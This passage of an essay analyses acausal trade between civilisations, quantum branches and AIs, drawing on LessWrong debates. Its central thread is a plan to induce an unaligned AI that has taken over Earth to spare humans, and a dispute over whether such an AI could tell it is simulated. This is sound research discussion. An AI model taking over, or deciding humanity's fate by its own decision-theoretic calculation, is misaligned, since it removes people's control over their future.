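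Some philosophers and physicists still dispute what these weights mean if every result happens. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Huw Price, 2008) describes two common objections to Everett's interpretation, that it can't make sense of probability at all and that it can't explain why probability should follow the Born rule. David Deutsch answered these objections by arguing that, on reasonable assumptions, a rational agent in Everett's world would have to use the Born rule when making decisions, and David Wallace developed the argument further. Even the critics agree on what the numbers are, but there is no such agreement about the weights in Tegmark's multiverse.

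### Infinitely many agents

If there are infinitely many universes, we also need weights to get an answer at all. Suppose a deal gains us 1 unit of value in infinitely many universes and loses us 1 unit in infinitely many others. If we pair each gain with a loss, the total is zero. If we instead count two gains before each loss, we never run out of either, and the total grows without limit. Neither total is the right one, because the universes are the same in both cases and have no natural order. Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* (2022) argues that we can't ignore such problems, because our choices might affect infinitely many people, causally or acausally.

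A simplicity prior solves the problem if there is a limit to how much is at stake in any one universe. Without a limit, it may fail because, as Carlsmith points out, values could grow as fast as the weights shrink. If the possible gain in the universe with weight 2⁻ⁿ is 2ⁿ, each universe contributes 1 and the sum is infinite. Matolcsi avoids this by capping the value that each distribution of worlds can contribute. Learning that there are a hundred times as many stars as we thought would then not make that distribution a hundred times as important.

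Drawing on a paper by Toby Ord, *PSA* proposes dropping weights and adding everything up with hyperreal numbers, a system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But the result still depends on the order of addition, and the post suggests that the only principled order might be one that a universal computer provides, which would bring back the problem of which computer to use.

### Universes that may not exist

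All of this assumes that there are other universes to weigh. *Why I am happy to reject the possibility of infinite worlds* argues that we have no evidence of infinite ones, since every instrument has a largest value it can measure, and mathematicians assume infinity as an axiom. That is a fair reason not to be confident in an infinite multiverse, but trade doesn't require one, because a finite universe that extends far enough beyond our horizon would have plenty of possible partners.

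The commenter on Ebtekar's post who wouldn't take Tegmark's mathematical universes for granted argued that if those universes don't exist, trading with them means satisfying the preferences of something nonexistent in return for a nonexistent reward. The commenter added that even the space outside our light cone might not be much larger than the space inside it, and that we know nothing definite about its shape.

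A civilisation that is unsure whether another universe exists could weight what happens there by the probability that it does. In the example of diamonds and widgets, A had to care more than a tenth as much about widgets in B as about its own. If A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B exists, it has to care more than a fifth as much. B must also think A is likely enough to exist for the trade to be worthwhile.

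The commenter would probably reject this calculation because it assigns a probability to existence. We say that a keyboard and the square root of two both exist, but we mean different things by it. On this view, we can't say how likely a mathematical universe is to exist until someone explains what its existence would mean.

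## Can the search be narrowed to likely partners?

A civilisation that has decided how much weight to give each universe still has far more candidates than it can examine. The commenter who made the claim about superintelligences wanted to rule out most candidates in advance, and others have suggested more ways to do this. A test removes about 10 bits from the search if one candidate in a thousand passes, and about 20 if one in a million does. For comparison, all the starlight within reach could power about 2^163 simulated histories, or 163 bits' worth.

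A test saves work only if the civilisation can apply it before running the simulation. Knowing that a lost book has a red cover makes it quicker to find on the shelves, but knowing a sentence from it doesn't help if you have to read every book to check.

### Partners who can consider us

Each partner has to predict the other. This excludes universes too small or short-lived to contain computers, and agents with no interest in partners they can't see. The commenter still allowed for some very strange partners, including ones whose physics lets computers quickly solve any problem whose answer is easy to check, such as fitting hundreds of lessons into a school timetable. Such agents could easily simulate us. We couldn't easily simulate them, but the commenter expected approximations to be good enough. They might be, unless the partner's choices depended on the exact answer to a problem we couldn't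 solve.

Limiting the search to candidates that can consider us probably removes few bits. Even if only one in a trillion qualifies, excluding the rest removes about 40 bits, and the capable agents that remain could still have almost any goal. The test also often doesn't help a searcher find these candidates, because the searcher may have to simulate a planet's evolution to learn whether it produces a civilisation.

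Someone else on LessWrong argued that merely imagining a trade narrows the candidates to those who would accept it. That is true, but it only describes the partners. We still wouldn't know how many there are or what they would give in return.

### Partners whose physics is close to ours

The commenter argued that if a partner wants molecular squiggles, we should look for it in universes with physics fairly similar to ours. This restriction removes many more bits. The standard model of particle physics, once extended to give neutrinos mass, has about 26 constants that the theory doesn't predict and physicists have to measure. Describing each to one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits, so covering every combination would take about 260 bits, even before accounting for life. Fixing the constants at our values removes all 260 bits.

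But the remaining list is still far too long to search. We have already seen that a civilisation couldn't work through every version of a single gene, and that calculation assumed our constants and chemistry.

The restriction also excludes the partners who might have the most to offer, though nobody has given a convincing example of what they would offer. One LessWrong user asked for a concrete case where it would make sense to trade with a universe that has completely different laws, and couldn't think of one. Another user's best guess was that intelligent species might evolve more densely in some universes than in others.

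Partners may not need similar physics if they trade computation. Any universe with a general-purpose computer and enough memory can run the same programs, so an agent that wants certain minds to exist, or certain games to be played, might accept them in a universe whose physics couldn't support its own body. Allowing such partners would add back many of the bits removed by restricting the search to similar physics.

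### Partners who are easy to please

The commenter's alien with concave preferences most wants a precise molecular squiggle but would accept granite spheres. Suppose the squiggle takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the alien's satisfaction with something that matches the first *n* bits is 1 − 2^(−*n*/20). The first 20 bits add 0.5, the next 20 add 0.25, and the next 20 add 0.125. If spheres match the first 20 bits, we can give the alien half its maximum satisfaction without knowing the other 980. If it cared only about perfect squiggles, we would need to know all 1,000.

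This restriction removes more bits than any other restriction on strangers, because it lets us treat a huge number of different agents as a single candidate. It works only if those agents accept some of the same goods and we know which goods those are. An alien that loves squiggles, for example, might settle for springs or tangled wire but have no use for spheres.

Being flexible about the kind of payment is different from being satisfied with a small amount. An alien might accept anything round but want as much of it as possible, or insist on perfect squiggles but be happy with a handful. Guessing what agents want works better if they are satisfied with small amounts, because we can divide our resources among many kinds of agent. Suppose there are 100 kinds, and each kind's satisfaction is the square root of its share of our resources. If we give each kind 1 per cent, each gets a tenth of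 the satisfaction it would get from everything we have. With a billion kinds and equal shares, each would get about 1/30,000 of that satisfaction.

Someone on LessWrong suggested a similar policy for an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation but doesn't know what the simulators value. The AI could be kind to every weaker agent, since about 10²² stars leave plenty of room for humans, octopuses and insects. A sceptic replied that there isn't enough room if the policy also covers agents who don't exist yet. The simulators might also be crystal people who don't want anyone to break rocks, and it would be hard to make granite spheres without offending them.

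Partners who are satisfied with small amounts also have less to gain from trade. If an agent's utility is the square root of everything it has, its first unit is worth 1 but its hundred-and-first is worth only 0.05. An agent that already controls a universe would have little reason to trade for more, unless it cared about each universe separately or couldn't make what it wanted in its own. A reader of Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) also doubted that preferences with such diminishing returns would last. Extra money is worth less to us partly because we use up the best opportunities to invest it in other goals, but future utilitarians would spend their resources directly on what they ultimately value.

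### Partners who would start with the same group

People who can't communicate can sometimes coordinate by choosing whatever seems most obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. Such a choice is now called a Schelling point.

One LessWrong commenter, drawing on a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, proposed that traders begin with a small group that every member would see as the obvious place to start. The commenter's example was the winners of the AI race, whether humans or AIs, in all the quantum branches that have split since the day ChatGPT came out. After making their deals, they could extend the coalition to branches that split earlier, then to worlds that differ in other ways, and perhaps eventually to worlds where logic itself is different.

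This restriction excludes every planet but Earth and every history that differs from ours before November 2022, so it removes an enormous number of bits. Members can also recognise the group easily, because all their branches contain that day. They might still choose different days, but if there were eight equally obvious dates and everyone chose independently, any two members would agree one time in eight, a loss of only 3 bits.

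Agents from different planets share no such day. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* pointed out that choosing policies updatelessly helps agents exploit existing coordination, but doesn't help them start coordinating if they hadn't previously thought about each other. The commenter who proposed the coalition also expected trades to become harder as the coalition widened, and didn't know how to please whoever is in power in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

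### Learning from species within reach

A civilisation could also use the species it meets to estimate what others are like. If it met 1,000 species and they were a random sample, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of any type that made up 0.3 per cent of the total, which is about 8 bits of rarity. With a million species, it would have the same chance of seeing a type as rare as three in a million, or about 18 bits.

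There may not be many aliens to study. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expansionist aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would already have taken over Earth. Species that don't expand could be closer. But all of them would have evolved under our laws of physics, so we wouldn't learn much about agents in universes with other laws, even from a very large survey.

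The civilisation could add simulated species to the sample, again stopping each simulation once an AI with fixed values had taken over. If the rest of the history would have taken a million times as much computation as the part simulated, stopping early extends the search by 20 bits. The civilisation would need to be right that the AI's values never change again, and to read those values from the AI's program or early behaviour. Matolcsi expects a mature civilisation could do this for AIs built by humans, by simulating how people came to create them.

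### Trading with other quantum branches

Matolcsi has a detailed plan for how humans in branches where alignment succeeded could bargain with AIs in branches where it failed. The humans would simulate many worlds on the verge of building AI. If an AI took over in one of the simulations but left the simulated humans free on Earth, the real humans would give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that takes over in reality can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it should give up Earth for a good chance of getting ten planets. Matolcsi regards this as basically the same as an acausal trade between the branches.

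In the discussion of the post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the survivors might have too little to offer. Suppose survival required 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. The surviving branches would then have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, or one part in 4 × 10²². There are roughly 4 × 10²² stars within reach, so even everything the survivors had would be worth only about one star to the AI.

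The number of lucky events needed depends on when the branches split. If they split just before the disaster, any survivors would remember us and want to help, but there would be almost none. If they split generations ago, there would be many more survivors, but they would have many more doomed populations to rescue, most of them strangers.

Matolcsi and another participant replied that quantum chance affects which children people conceive, and so whether Soares was born. If his work makes an AI takeover even one ten-billionth less likely, a single quantum event a few decades ago changed the odds by that much, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 quantum events would very likely be enough to save a doomed world if we could go back 50 years, but guessed that it would take more if we started today.

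A weight of one in ten billion would still be too small for a deal. Leaving humans on Earth might delay the AI's expansion, and each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies beyond its reach. Matolcsi estimates that the AI could lose up to one hundred-millionth of its resources per year of delay if aliens are also expanding towards us. If the survivors were willing to give up a millionth of their resources, their branches would need about 1 per cent as much weight as the branches where the AI won to make up for the larger loss, and 0.02 per cent to make up for the smaller one.

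The survivors also have to know what the AI wants. One reader supposed that describing an AI's goals takes 100 bits, which would allow about 10³⁰ possible AIs, too many to give 10 planets to each. Matolcsi replied that each surviving branch could pick one AI with a quantum random device and give planets only to that one. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of AI. Each takes over in a quarter of the doomed branches and receives planets in a quarter of the surviving ones, so it does as well from the deal as if it were the only kind. The same is true of 10³⁰ kinds. The number of possible AIs therefore doesn't matter if the device picks each kind about as often as it really arises, but errors in the survivors' model would make the deal less valuable to the AIs.

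It is less clear that the survivors would want to give up planets to save Earth in other branches. Matolcsi wanted to promise now to do it, for fear of caring less about the doomed worlds after a million comfortable years. One reader replied that nothing we do today could bind our future selves. Another doubted that the preference made sense, arguing that if you want at least one human society to survive, your own is enough, and if you want more, you can create them in your own branch. Matolcsi thought this was probably right but still felt that the trade was obviously a good deal.

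### Probes from rival factions

In 2026, a LessWrong user described a case in which trade would be even easier. Several factions on Earth fail to agree on what to do with their space probes. They don't want to go to war or give the probes compromise goals, so they divide up space, and each faction sends out AIs to pursue its own values.

When the probes arrive, the AIs build up their industry and turn much of the stellar matter and energy into computronium. At first they use it to work out how best to achieve their own goals. That makes them curious about what the other AIs are doing, but the expansion of space has carried them beyond each other's horizons, so they run simulations to find out. They may also know what is in the other AIs' regions from seeing old light from galaxies there. Many of them conclude that they would all be better off if they swapped places. They can't physically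 do this, so each does what another AI wants if and only if its simulations suggest that the other is likely enough to do the same in return.

The user thought these AIs would be foolish not to consider acausal trade, but admitted that the story is set up to favour it. The user also found it plausible that limits on simulation would make trade across a wider multiverse impossible.

In the story, the AIs have almost no searching to do. Each knows that the others exist and could carry a copy of their original programs. With ten factions, identifying which one sent a particular probe takes little more than 3 bits. The factions could even have installed identical code for making trades, so that CliqueBot's fragile method of cooperating only with an exact match would work. That would be close to an ordinary contract signed before departure, with the terms left open. The AIs still couldn't be sure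 that the other probes had survived the journey or kept their original goals.

A partial swap can benefit two AIs even if their regions are identical. Suppose each has 100 galaxies, half useful only for its own faction's purposes and half useful only for the other's. If each uses the second half on the other's behalf, each faction gets 100 useful galaxies instead of 50. A complete swap might gain them little, since the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales.

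### Finding one partner and averaging over the rest

The sceptic wasn't persuaded by any of the restrictions, because A would still have to average over every remaining agent, which would make its expected gain from each trade small.

A doesn't need to examine every agent to estimate that average, though. It can ignore any that seem as likely to punish sphere-making as to reward it, and it could check some of the rest. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* similarly suggested that civilisations could simulate a sample of the others and trade based on statistics. *Acausal normalcy* goes further and recommends making what all the traders together would value instead of dealing with them one at a time.

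Small gains from each trade don't rule out trade either, because A can give correspondingly little in return. A can't reduce the computation needed for the search in the same way, but simulating one history would take only 10³⁶ of its 10⁸⁵ operations. Examining a partner would therefore be worthwhile if A expected to gain more than about 10⁻⁴⁹ of its resources from the trade. But A also has to use operations on candidates that turn out not to be partners. If it can examine 10⁴⁹ candidates and only one in 10⁶⁰ is a real partner, it will almost certainly find none.

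### From relatives to strangers

The claim that superintelligences would find some way to trade could be literally true even if they traded only with relatives. A deal between probes beyond each other's horizons would count, and so would one between quantum branches. But these partners couldn't provide the incentive the commenter had in mind, which was surviving the end of our universe. Other branches and distant regions of space have the same laws of physics as we do, so if heat death ends our civilisation, it will presumably end theirs too. A partner that could host us for longer would have to live under different laws, and we would have no common past from which to infer what it was like.

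Starting with relatives and widening the coalition doesn't teach a civilisation more about strangers, because the coalition's members can't communicate to combine what they know. A civilisation that has traded with a thousand other branches knows no more about universes with different physics than it could have worked out alone. It could still look for strangers who are easy to please, which would narrow the search greatly if it knew what they would accept.

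## How accurately must a partner be predicted?

A random device would let the survivors of one AI race deal with 10³⁰ kinds of AI as easily as with four, as long as it picks each kind about as often as that kind arises. The survivors would have to estimate those frequencies. If their estimates were badly wrong, most of their planets would go to kinds of AI that have never taken over anywhere, and an AI that had taken over could expect almost nothing in return for sparing anyone.

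Nate Soares and David Matolcsi argued about this in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi proposed that the survivors reward simulated AIs that spare people, so that real ones would spare people too. Soares replied that each bit of uncertainty a distant civilisation still has about who exists halves the amount it can offer for one particular population.

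Soares didn't think the rarity of survivors would rule out trade by itself. Suppose one branch in a billion survives. Each surviving civilisation could flip 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion that died, and spend a millionth of its resources on that one. Each dead civilisation would then get 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe, or about 40 million stars, after allowing for how rare the survivors are.

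But the survivors can only list civilisations that might plausibly have existed and died. Soares's top guess was that even after spending a star's worth of resources on improving the list, they would still have 50 or more bits of uncertainty. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, they then couldn't buy a single star for the dead even if they gave up everything they owned. Soares thought 1,000 bits was also quite possible, in which case they could buy practically nothing.

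### A gas that was once in a corner

To explain why so many bits might be left over, Soares compared the survivors' problem with predicting the molecules of a gas. In his example, a box holds a mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, which all started in one corner making up an eighth of the box and spread out long ago. Someone could easily invent positions and velocities for the molecules that match today's temperature and pressure, but would find it very hard to invent ones that would take the gas back into the corner if the motion were run backwards.

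If a random arrangement of the molecules is traced back in time, each molecule has roughly a one-in-eight chance of having started in the corner, and all of them must have started there. Someone who knows only the temperature and pressure is therefore about 2 × 10²⁴ bits more uncertain than someone who also knows about the corner and can work out what follows from it. The number of arrangements that could have come from the corner hasn't grown, because two different states never merge and one never splits. Those arrangements are now scattered very thinly among others that have the same temperature and pressure but didn't come from the corner.

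Soares pictured the real quantum branches in the same way, as thin wiggly curves drawn over a disk. It is easy to choose a point on the disk and draw a plausible curve through it, but much harder to choose only points that lie on the real curves. Starting the simulation a little earlier doesn't help much. The gas already filled nearly the whole box ten minutes ago, so an invented arrangement from that time is almost as likely to be an impostor. You would have to start from when the gas was in the corner. Similarly, a civilisation would have to start from something like the Big Bang, which would mean simulating a good part of the multiverse.

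### Which uncertainty counts

Some of the survivors' uncertainty comes from real variety among AIs and some from mistakes in the survivors' model. These two sources affect a trade differently, and information theory has a standard way to separate them. Let *p*(*x*) be the true share of doomed branches in which an AI of kind *x* takes over, and *q*(*x*) the share that the survivors' model predicts.

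The *entropy* of the true distribution is

H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions you would need to identify an AI if you knew the true shares and chose your questions well. The *cross-entropy* is

H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *q*(*x*),

which is roughly the number you would need if you chose your questions using the survivors' model. The difference is the number of excess bits,

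N = H(*p*, *q*) − H(*p*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)].

N is never negative, and it is zero only if the model is exactly right.

For example, suppose only four kinds of AI ever take over, and they are equally common. The entropy is then 2 bits. The survivors' model gives equal weight to 4,096 kinds, including these four, so the cross-entropy is 12 bits and N is 10.

In a trade with the whole population, an AI of kind *x* has to spare people in a share *p*(*x*) of the doomed branches, and receives planets in a share *q*(*x*) of the surviving ones. Let *c* be what sparing people costs it, *b* the payment, and *w* the total weight of the surviving branches divided by that of the doomed ones. The AI gains from the deal if

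*w* × *b* × *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) > *c*.

A rare kind of AI is seldom compensated, but it also seldom has to spare anyone, so its rarity cancels out. In the example, *q*/*p* is 1/4,096 divided by 1/4, which is 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰. Only the 10 excess bits therefore reduce the compensation.

Now suppose the survivors want to save the people of one particular branch, and nobody is doing the same for the other branches. The AI there must spare its people in full, but the survivors pick the right kind of AI only once in 4,096 attempts, so all 12 bits count against this deal. Even with a perfect model, 2 bits would remain, because the survivors still wouldn't know which of the four AIs they were dealing with.

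Soares asked mainly about the second case, whether anyone would spend resources on "us in particular". In the thread he first used N for the entropy of the survivors' distribution and later for the cross-entropy. Both include the real variety among AIs, so they overstate the obstacle to trading with a whole population. But the gas example is about the excess, so correcting the definition doesn't answer the objection.

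One reader of the post suggested a way to avoid the larger penalty. A survivor could try to resurrect someone by creating a person from a file of random quantum bits. This would almost certainly create the wrong person, but survivors in other branches would be trying the same thing, and one of them might be looking for that person. The method would work if the random files described each person who had really lived about as often as that person occurred across the branches. But nearly all files of random bits describe nobody, so N would be enormous. The survivors would first need a good model of which people are likely, and then draw at random from it.

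N is an average, so it can also make the prospects for trade look worse than they are. If the survivors' model leaves out one real kind of AI, N is infinite, but the survivors can still trade with all the other kinds.

### Ten bits and a hundred bits

The next table assumes that the surviving branches have as much weight as the doomed ones and that the model's errors affect every kind of AI equally. Each civilisation can reach about 4 × 10²² stars.

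| Excess bits (N) | Payments divided by | Value to the AI of everything the survivors own, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 × 10²² |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 40 million |
| 75 | about 4 × 10²² | 1 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

With ten excess bits, the survivors have to offer more, but a deal is still possible. Suppose they offer a millionth of their resources. The ten bits divide the value of this offer by about 1,000, so it is worth about a billionth of a universe to the AI. Matolcsi's estimates of what the AI would lose from a year's delay ranged from one five-billionth of its resources to one hundred-millionth. The offer is worth about five times the lower estimate but only a tenth of the higher one. To cover the higher one, the survivors would have to offer slightly more than a hundred-thousandth of their resources.

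With 100 excess bits, the survivors could not offer the AI enough to make it leave the Earth alone. Everything they own would be worth about a thirty-millionth of a star to the AI, which is roughly the mass of the Moon if the star is like the Sun. The Earth is about 80 times heavier than the Moon.

If the survivors offer a millionth of their resources, the deal breaks even at about 7 excess bits of error on the higher estimate of the AI's loss and 12 on the lower. If they offer everything, it breaks even at about 27 and 32 bits, so increasing the offer a millionfold makes up for only 20 more bits of error. The break-even point is lower if the surviving branches have less weight than the doomed ones. With a thousandth of the weight, it falls by 10 bits.

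### Does the AI know any better?

Matolcsi thought Soares had overlooked the AI's own ignorance. The survivors may be bad at working out which AIs arise in reality, but an AI that has only just taken over is unlikely to be better at it than a galaxy-spanning civilisation of superintelligences. If the AI can't tell whether it is the sort that arises in reality or only in simulations, the survivors' mistakes shouldn't affect what it does.

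Matolcsi imagined a world with just two AIs, one real and one in a simulation run by aliens. One wants paperclips and the other corkscrews, and their surroundings are quite different. God tells both that they are the only two. The simulated AI gets ten real planets if it gives up a simulated one, while the real AI gets nothing for giving up a planet. Neither can tell which it is, so Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet. The aliens would then have influenced the real AI without simulating anything like it.

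Soares objected that God, by saying there are only two AIs of about equal weight, removes the problem of there being far too many AIs to simulate. Without God's help, a real AI would assign some probability *p* to being in an ordinary branch and about *p* × 2⁻ᴺ to being in a simulation. It would be almost certain that it was real unless the survivors ran exponentially many simulations.

Matolcsi replied that the AI should apply the same penalty to both possibilities, because it doesn't know how likely its world was to arise in reality either. Suppose evolved life succeeds at alignment in half of all branches, and in each of those branches runs two simulations of worlds where an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should think it has a 2/3 chance of being simulated. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per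 second squared, that its makers have two eyes and that one of them is called Sam Altman. Some of these facts may be very unlikely in reality, but the AI can't tell which, so each fact is as surprising if the AI is real as if it is simulated, and its estimate stays at 2/3.

The disagreement affects the AI's odds of being simulated. After it looks around, these are 2 × *q*/*p* to 1, where *q* is now the frequency of its observations in the simulations and *p* their frequency in real takeovers. If its best estimate of *p* is the same as the survivors', *q*/*p* is 1 and the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. If it could calculate *p* exactly and found 10 excess bits, *q*/*p* would be 1/1,024 and the odds would be 2 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. If a real AI gives up one planet by sparing people and a simulated one gains ten, then at 2/3 the AI expects to gain 6.7 planets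 and lose 0.3. At 0.2 per cent, it expects to gain 0.02 and lose almost a whole planet.

### The cost of pointing to a simulation

Another reader answered Matolcsi by treating the AI as an ideal reasoner that gives more weight to shorter programs. A program that explains the AI's observations as real has to describe the quantum multiverse and pick out a branch. A program that explains them as simulated also has to pick out a spacefaring civilisation in that branch, and one particular simulation among everything the civilisation is doing. This makes the second program longer, so the AI should think it is probably real. Soares endorsed this argument.

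Matolcsi didn't think it would take a longer program to point to a simulated AI than to a real one. For a real AI, the program has to specify a branch, the Earth, and a time and place on it. For a simulated one, it has to specify a branch, the planet with the computer, and a time and place in the simulation. If the computer seemed to make a difference, the survivors could instead let life evolve on a real planet and watch from space until it built an AI. A preference for short programs wouldn't favour the Earth over that planet.

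Soares agreed that this would be right if the survivors could run only one simulation. But they could run about 2ᴺ different ones, and specifying which one they chose takes N more bits. He thought letting life evolve on another planet would hardly reduce those bits, just as starting to simulate the gas ten minutes earlier hardly helps. Using AIs built by independently evolved aliens was a separate idea, but then the survivors wouldn't need to hide or simulate anything. They could ask any AI they met whether it had saved a copy of the species that built it, and offer a star for the copy.

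Matolcsi has the stronger argument about location, because the number of bits needed to find a computer doesn't grow with the errors in the survivors' model. But the N bits still leave open whether the AI can work out how often worlds like its own arise in reality.

Soares argued that the AI can assume its world is real even if it can't do the calculation. An AI that sees an orderly world will conclude that it has an orderly past, because that is by far the simplest explanation. AIs in worlds that never arise would reason the same way and be wrong, but no such AIs exist, so nobody makes the mistake. Soares called this "a too-clever-by-half inelegant hack" and noted that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason about hypotheses they can't check.

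### How the exchange ended

Matolcsi was frustrated enough to offer Soares a $100 bet, to be settled by judges they both trusted. Soares accepted, provided they could agree on the judges and the terms. While they were drafting the bet in private, Matolcsi persuaded Soares that the objection was wrong, so the bet never took place.

Soares conceded two points and called his own argument that survivors can't concentrate their simulations on real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect". First, the survivors' distribution needn't be more spread out than the physical one in any relevant sense. The survivors may be very uncertain about which AIs exist, but their simulations still take place in branches with plenty of weight. They could also wait until a nearby alien species was about to launch a dangerous AI and use that AI as their sample, which the laws of physics would then determine. Second, AIs should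 accept the survivors' offers even if the distribution is very spread out, because AIs as a whole would end up controlling more of the multiverse. This holds only if the simulations are convincing and the AIs can't predict any difference in values between real and simulated AIs.

The reader who had raised the point about program length thought Soares had conceded too much. The reader argued that if the survivors' model is very spread out, most of the worlds it contains never arise in reality. An ideal reasoner in a real world would probably find that nobody had simulated a world exactly like its own, and would know at once that it was real. Soares agreed that this makes it hard to fool a superintelligence, and that the survivors' purchasing power drops dramatically if they can't fool one. But he thought this didn't matter, since the survivors could still trade with AIs built by nearby aliens.

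Soares still believed that the plan amounts to AIs selling copies of their makers to aliens. Some aliens might buy us to keep a bargain, but others would have strange reasons, so he expected the results to be weird and not reliably nice. Matolcsi still wanted to run some simulations that didn't rely on evolved aliens. These were meant to reassure AIs that civilisations do make such offers, even if the AIs find no friendly aliens nearby.

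The outcome is less helpful to two mature superintelligences than to Matolcsi's survivors. In Matolcsi's plan, an AI has to commit to sparing people before it becomes much smarter, while it still can't tell whether it is in a simulation. A trader that has already turned galaxies into computers is past that stage. A history is often easier to check than to invent, so the trader might spot a fake one even if it is no better than its partner at inventing realistic histories. In the gas example, checking only requires running one arrangement backwards to see whether the gas ends up in the corner.

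Nobody has proposed a similar test for civilisations, and a simulation that leaves out most of the molecules couldn't be run backwards like the gas. If such a test existed, the survivors could keep only the simulations that passed. With 100 excess bits spread evenly, they would have to discard about 10³⁰ histories for each one they kept. If they could run 10⁴⁹ histories in total, they would have about 10¹⁹ left. With 1,000 excess bits, they would almost certainly never find one that passed.

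### Values, choices and histories

Soares's second concession requires real and simulated AIs to have similar values, but not matching histories. This greatly affects N, because a model can be right about values even when it is badly wrong about histories.

In the gas example, a model given only the temperature and pressure is wrong about the molecules by roughly 2 × 10²⁴ bits, but it predicts almost perfectly how hard the gas will push on a piston. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day 50 years from now, but a forecaster can estimate what share of days will be wet.

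In general, the excess splits into two parts:

N(history) = N(values) + N(history, given values).

The last term is the average excess in the model's description of histories among AIs with the same values. Neither part can be negative, so ignoring details that don't affect the deal cannot raise N. Suppose there are four equally common goals, and each can come about through 2²⁰ equally likely histories. The survivors' model has the right goals in the right proportions, but allows 2¹²⁰ equally likely histories for each, including all the real ones. It has 100 excess bits about histories and none about values, so if the survivors only need the values, they pay the full amount. If the model spread its weight equally over 4,096 goals, including the real four, it would have 10 excess bits about values, and these would still count towards N.

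In a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi expected the mix of values in the survivors' simulations to be about right. The survivors don't have to read an AI's values, since they give each simulated AI its planets and let it use them.

But some details of history affect values. If the simulated engineers were more careful than real ones usually are, or trained their AIs on different data, the simulations might produce AI goals in the wrong proportions. Evidence from the survivors' own branch is biased, because its engineers succeeded. Knowing the values of real AIs to within 7 bits seems far easier than knowing their histories that well, but neither Soares nor Matolcsi estimated how many excess bits there would be.

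The survivors also have to predict whether an AI would return the favour. If only one in eight would, and the survivors reward all of them because they can't tell which, they waste seven-eighths of what they give. This is the same loss that 3 excess bits would cause. In Matolcsi's plan, the survivors avoid this waste by watching what each simulated AI does before rewarding it.

These predictions don't have to be very accurate. Suppose the survivors predict an AI's choice correctly with probability *a*, whatever it chooses, and pay it *b* if they predict that it will spare people. An AI that spares people is paid with probability *a*, and one that doesn't is paid by mistake with probability 1 − *a*. If the AI takes account of the prediction, sparing people is worthwhile when

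(2*a* − 1) × *b* > *c*.

If what the AI receives is worth 10 times what it gives up, any prediction accuracy above 55 per cent is enough. At 100 times, the threshold falls to 50.5 per cent. An error in predicting the AI's choice therefore reduces the value of the deal only in proportion to its size, while each additional bit of error about which AIs exist halves that value.

How much a trader must know about its partner also depends on what the partner wants in return. An AI that spares people on Earth doesn't need a description of them, because they already exist. A trader in another universe that agreed to keep our civilisation going would have to recreate us. If we insist on surviving as ourselves, it would have to recreate particular people, and all of its uncertainty about us would matter. It would need to know far less if we would accept happy beings broadly like us, but then we would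 have given up the survival that made the deal attractive.

At the other extreme, a rough description is enough to predict a partner that wants granite spheres. We need to know little more than how common such partners are and whether they reciprocate. For partners in universes with other physical laws, though, even rough frequencies depend on the choice of reference machine. If two civilisations use machines that give such partners weights differing by up to 16 bits, that alone could reduce what they make for each other by a factor of as much as 65,000. The trade could still be worthwhile if each side were a million times better at making what the other wants, but not if each were only ten times better.

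## Does trade survive if each civilisation can examine only a sample?

A civilisation that could simulate 10⁴⁹ histories might still have far more possible partners than that. It would have to examine some of them and guess about the rest. In 2026, commenters on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a post by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on moral public goods, discussed whether trade could survive this limit.

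Davidson argued that traders would want to simulate our world because it is close to the point at which a civilisation can lock in deals. Someone who simulated it for entertainment would also find out who ends up in power, what they value and whether they want to trade, and could sell this information to traders in their own universe. One reader replied that the entertainers' sample might be biased. If they ran an event ten times and used the most exciting version, traders would learn less from it and pay less for it.

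Another reader thought the post sounded too confident, because nobody has found a decision theory that supports acausal trade and has no serious flaws. Davidson didn't think we need to solve decision theory first, since several theories seem to favour trade and it is enough if some powerful agents follow one of them.

The reader told Davidson that trade could also fail because there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Each civilisation can simulate only a sample and base its trades on the statistics. This tempts others to free-ride by accepting benefits from civilisations that never simulated them in particular and giving nothing in return. If enough of them did this, trade might break down altogether.

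Suppose A simulates a thousand sphere-lovers, finds that 900 of them make triangles for others, and makes spheres in return. A sphere-lover outside the sample benefits as much as the 900 do, whether or not it makes any triangles.

Forethought describes the same problem with goods that many people value for moral reasons, and finds it surprisingly hard to solve even when people can talk to each other. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one refusal stops it from taking effect. If only 90 per cent need to sign, each person has a reason to sign only if their signature might be decisive, which is very unlikely in a large population. People might even change their values to stop wanting the good, hoping that others would then pay for it without them.

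Davidson replied that if each civilisation simulates a million others, about a million others should simulate each civilisation. Adding civilisations increases both the number to examine and the number examining them. Each could then give resources only to the civilisations it simulates, and only if it sees them being generous to the ones they simulate. Davidson thought this would be a stable equilibrium, but wondered whether civilisations could reach it.

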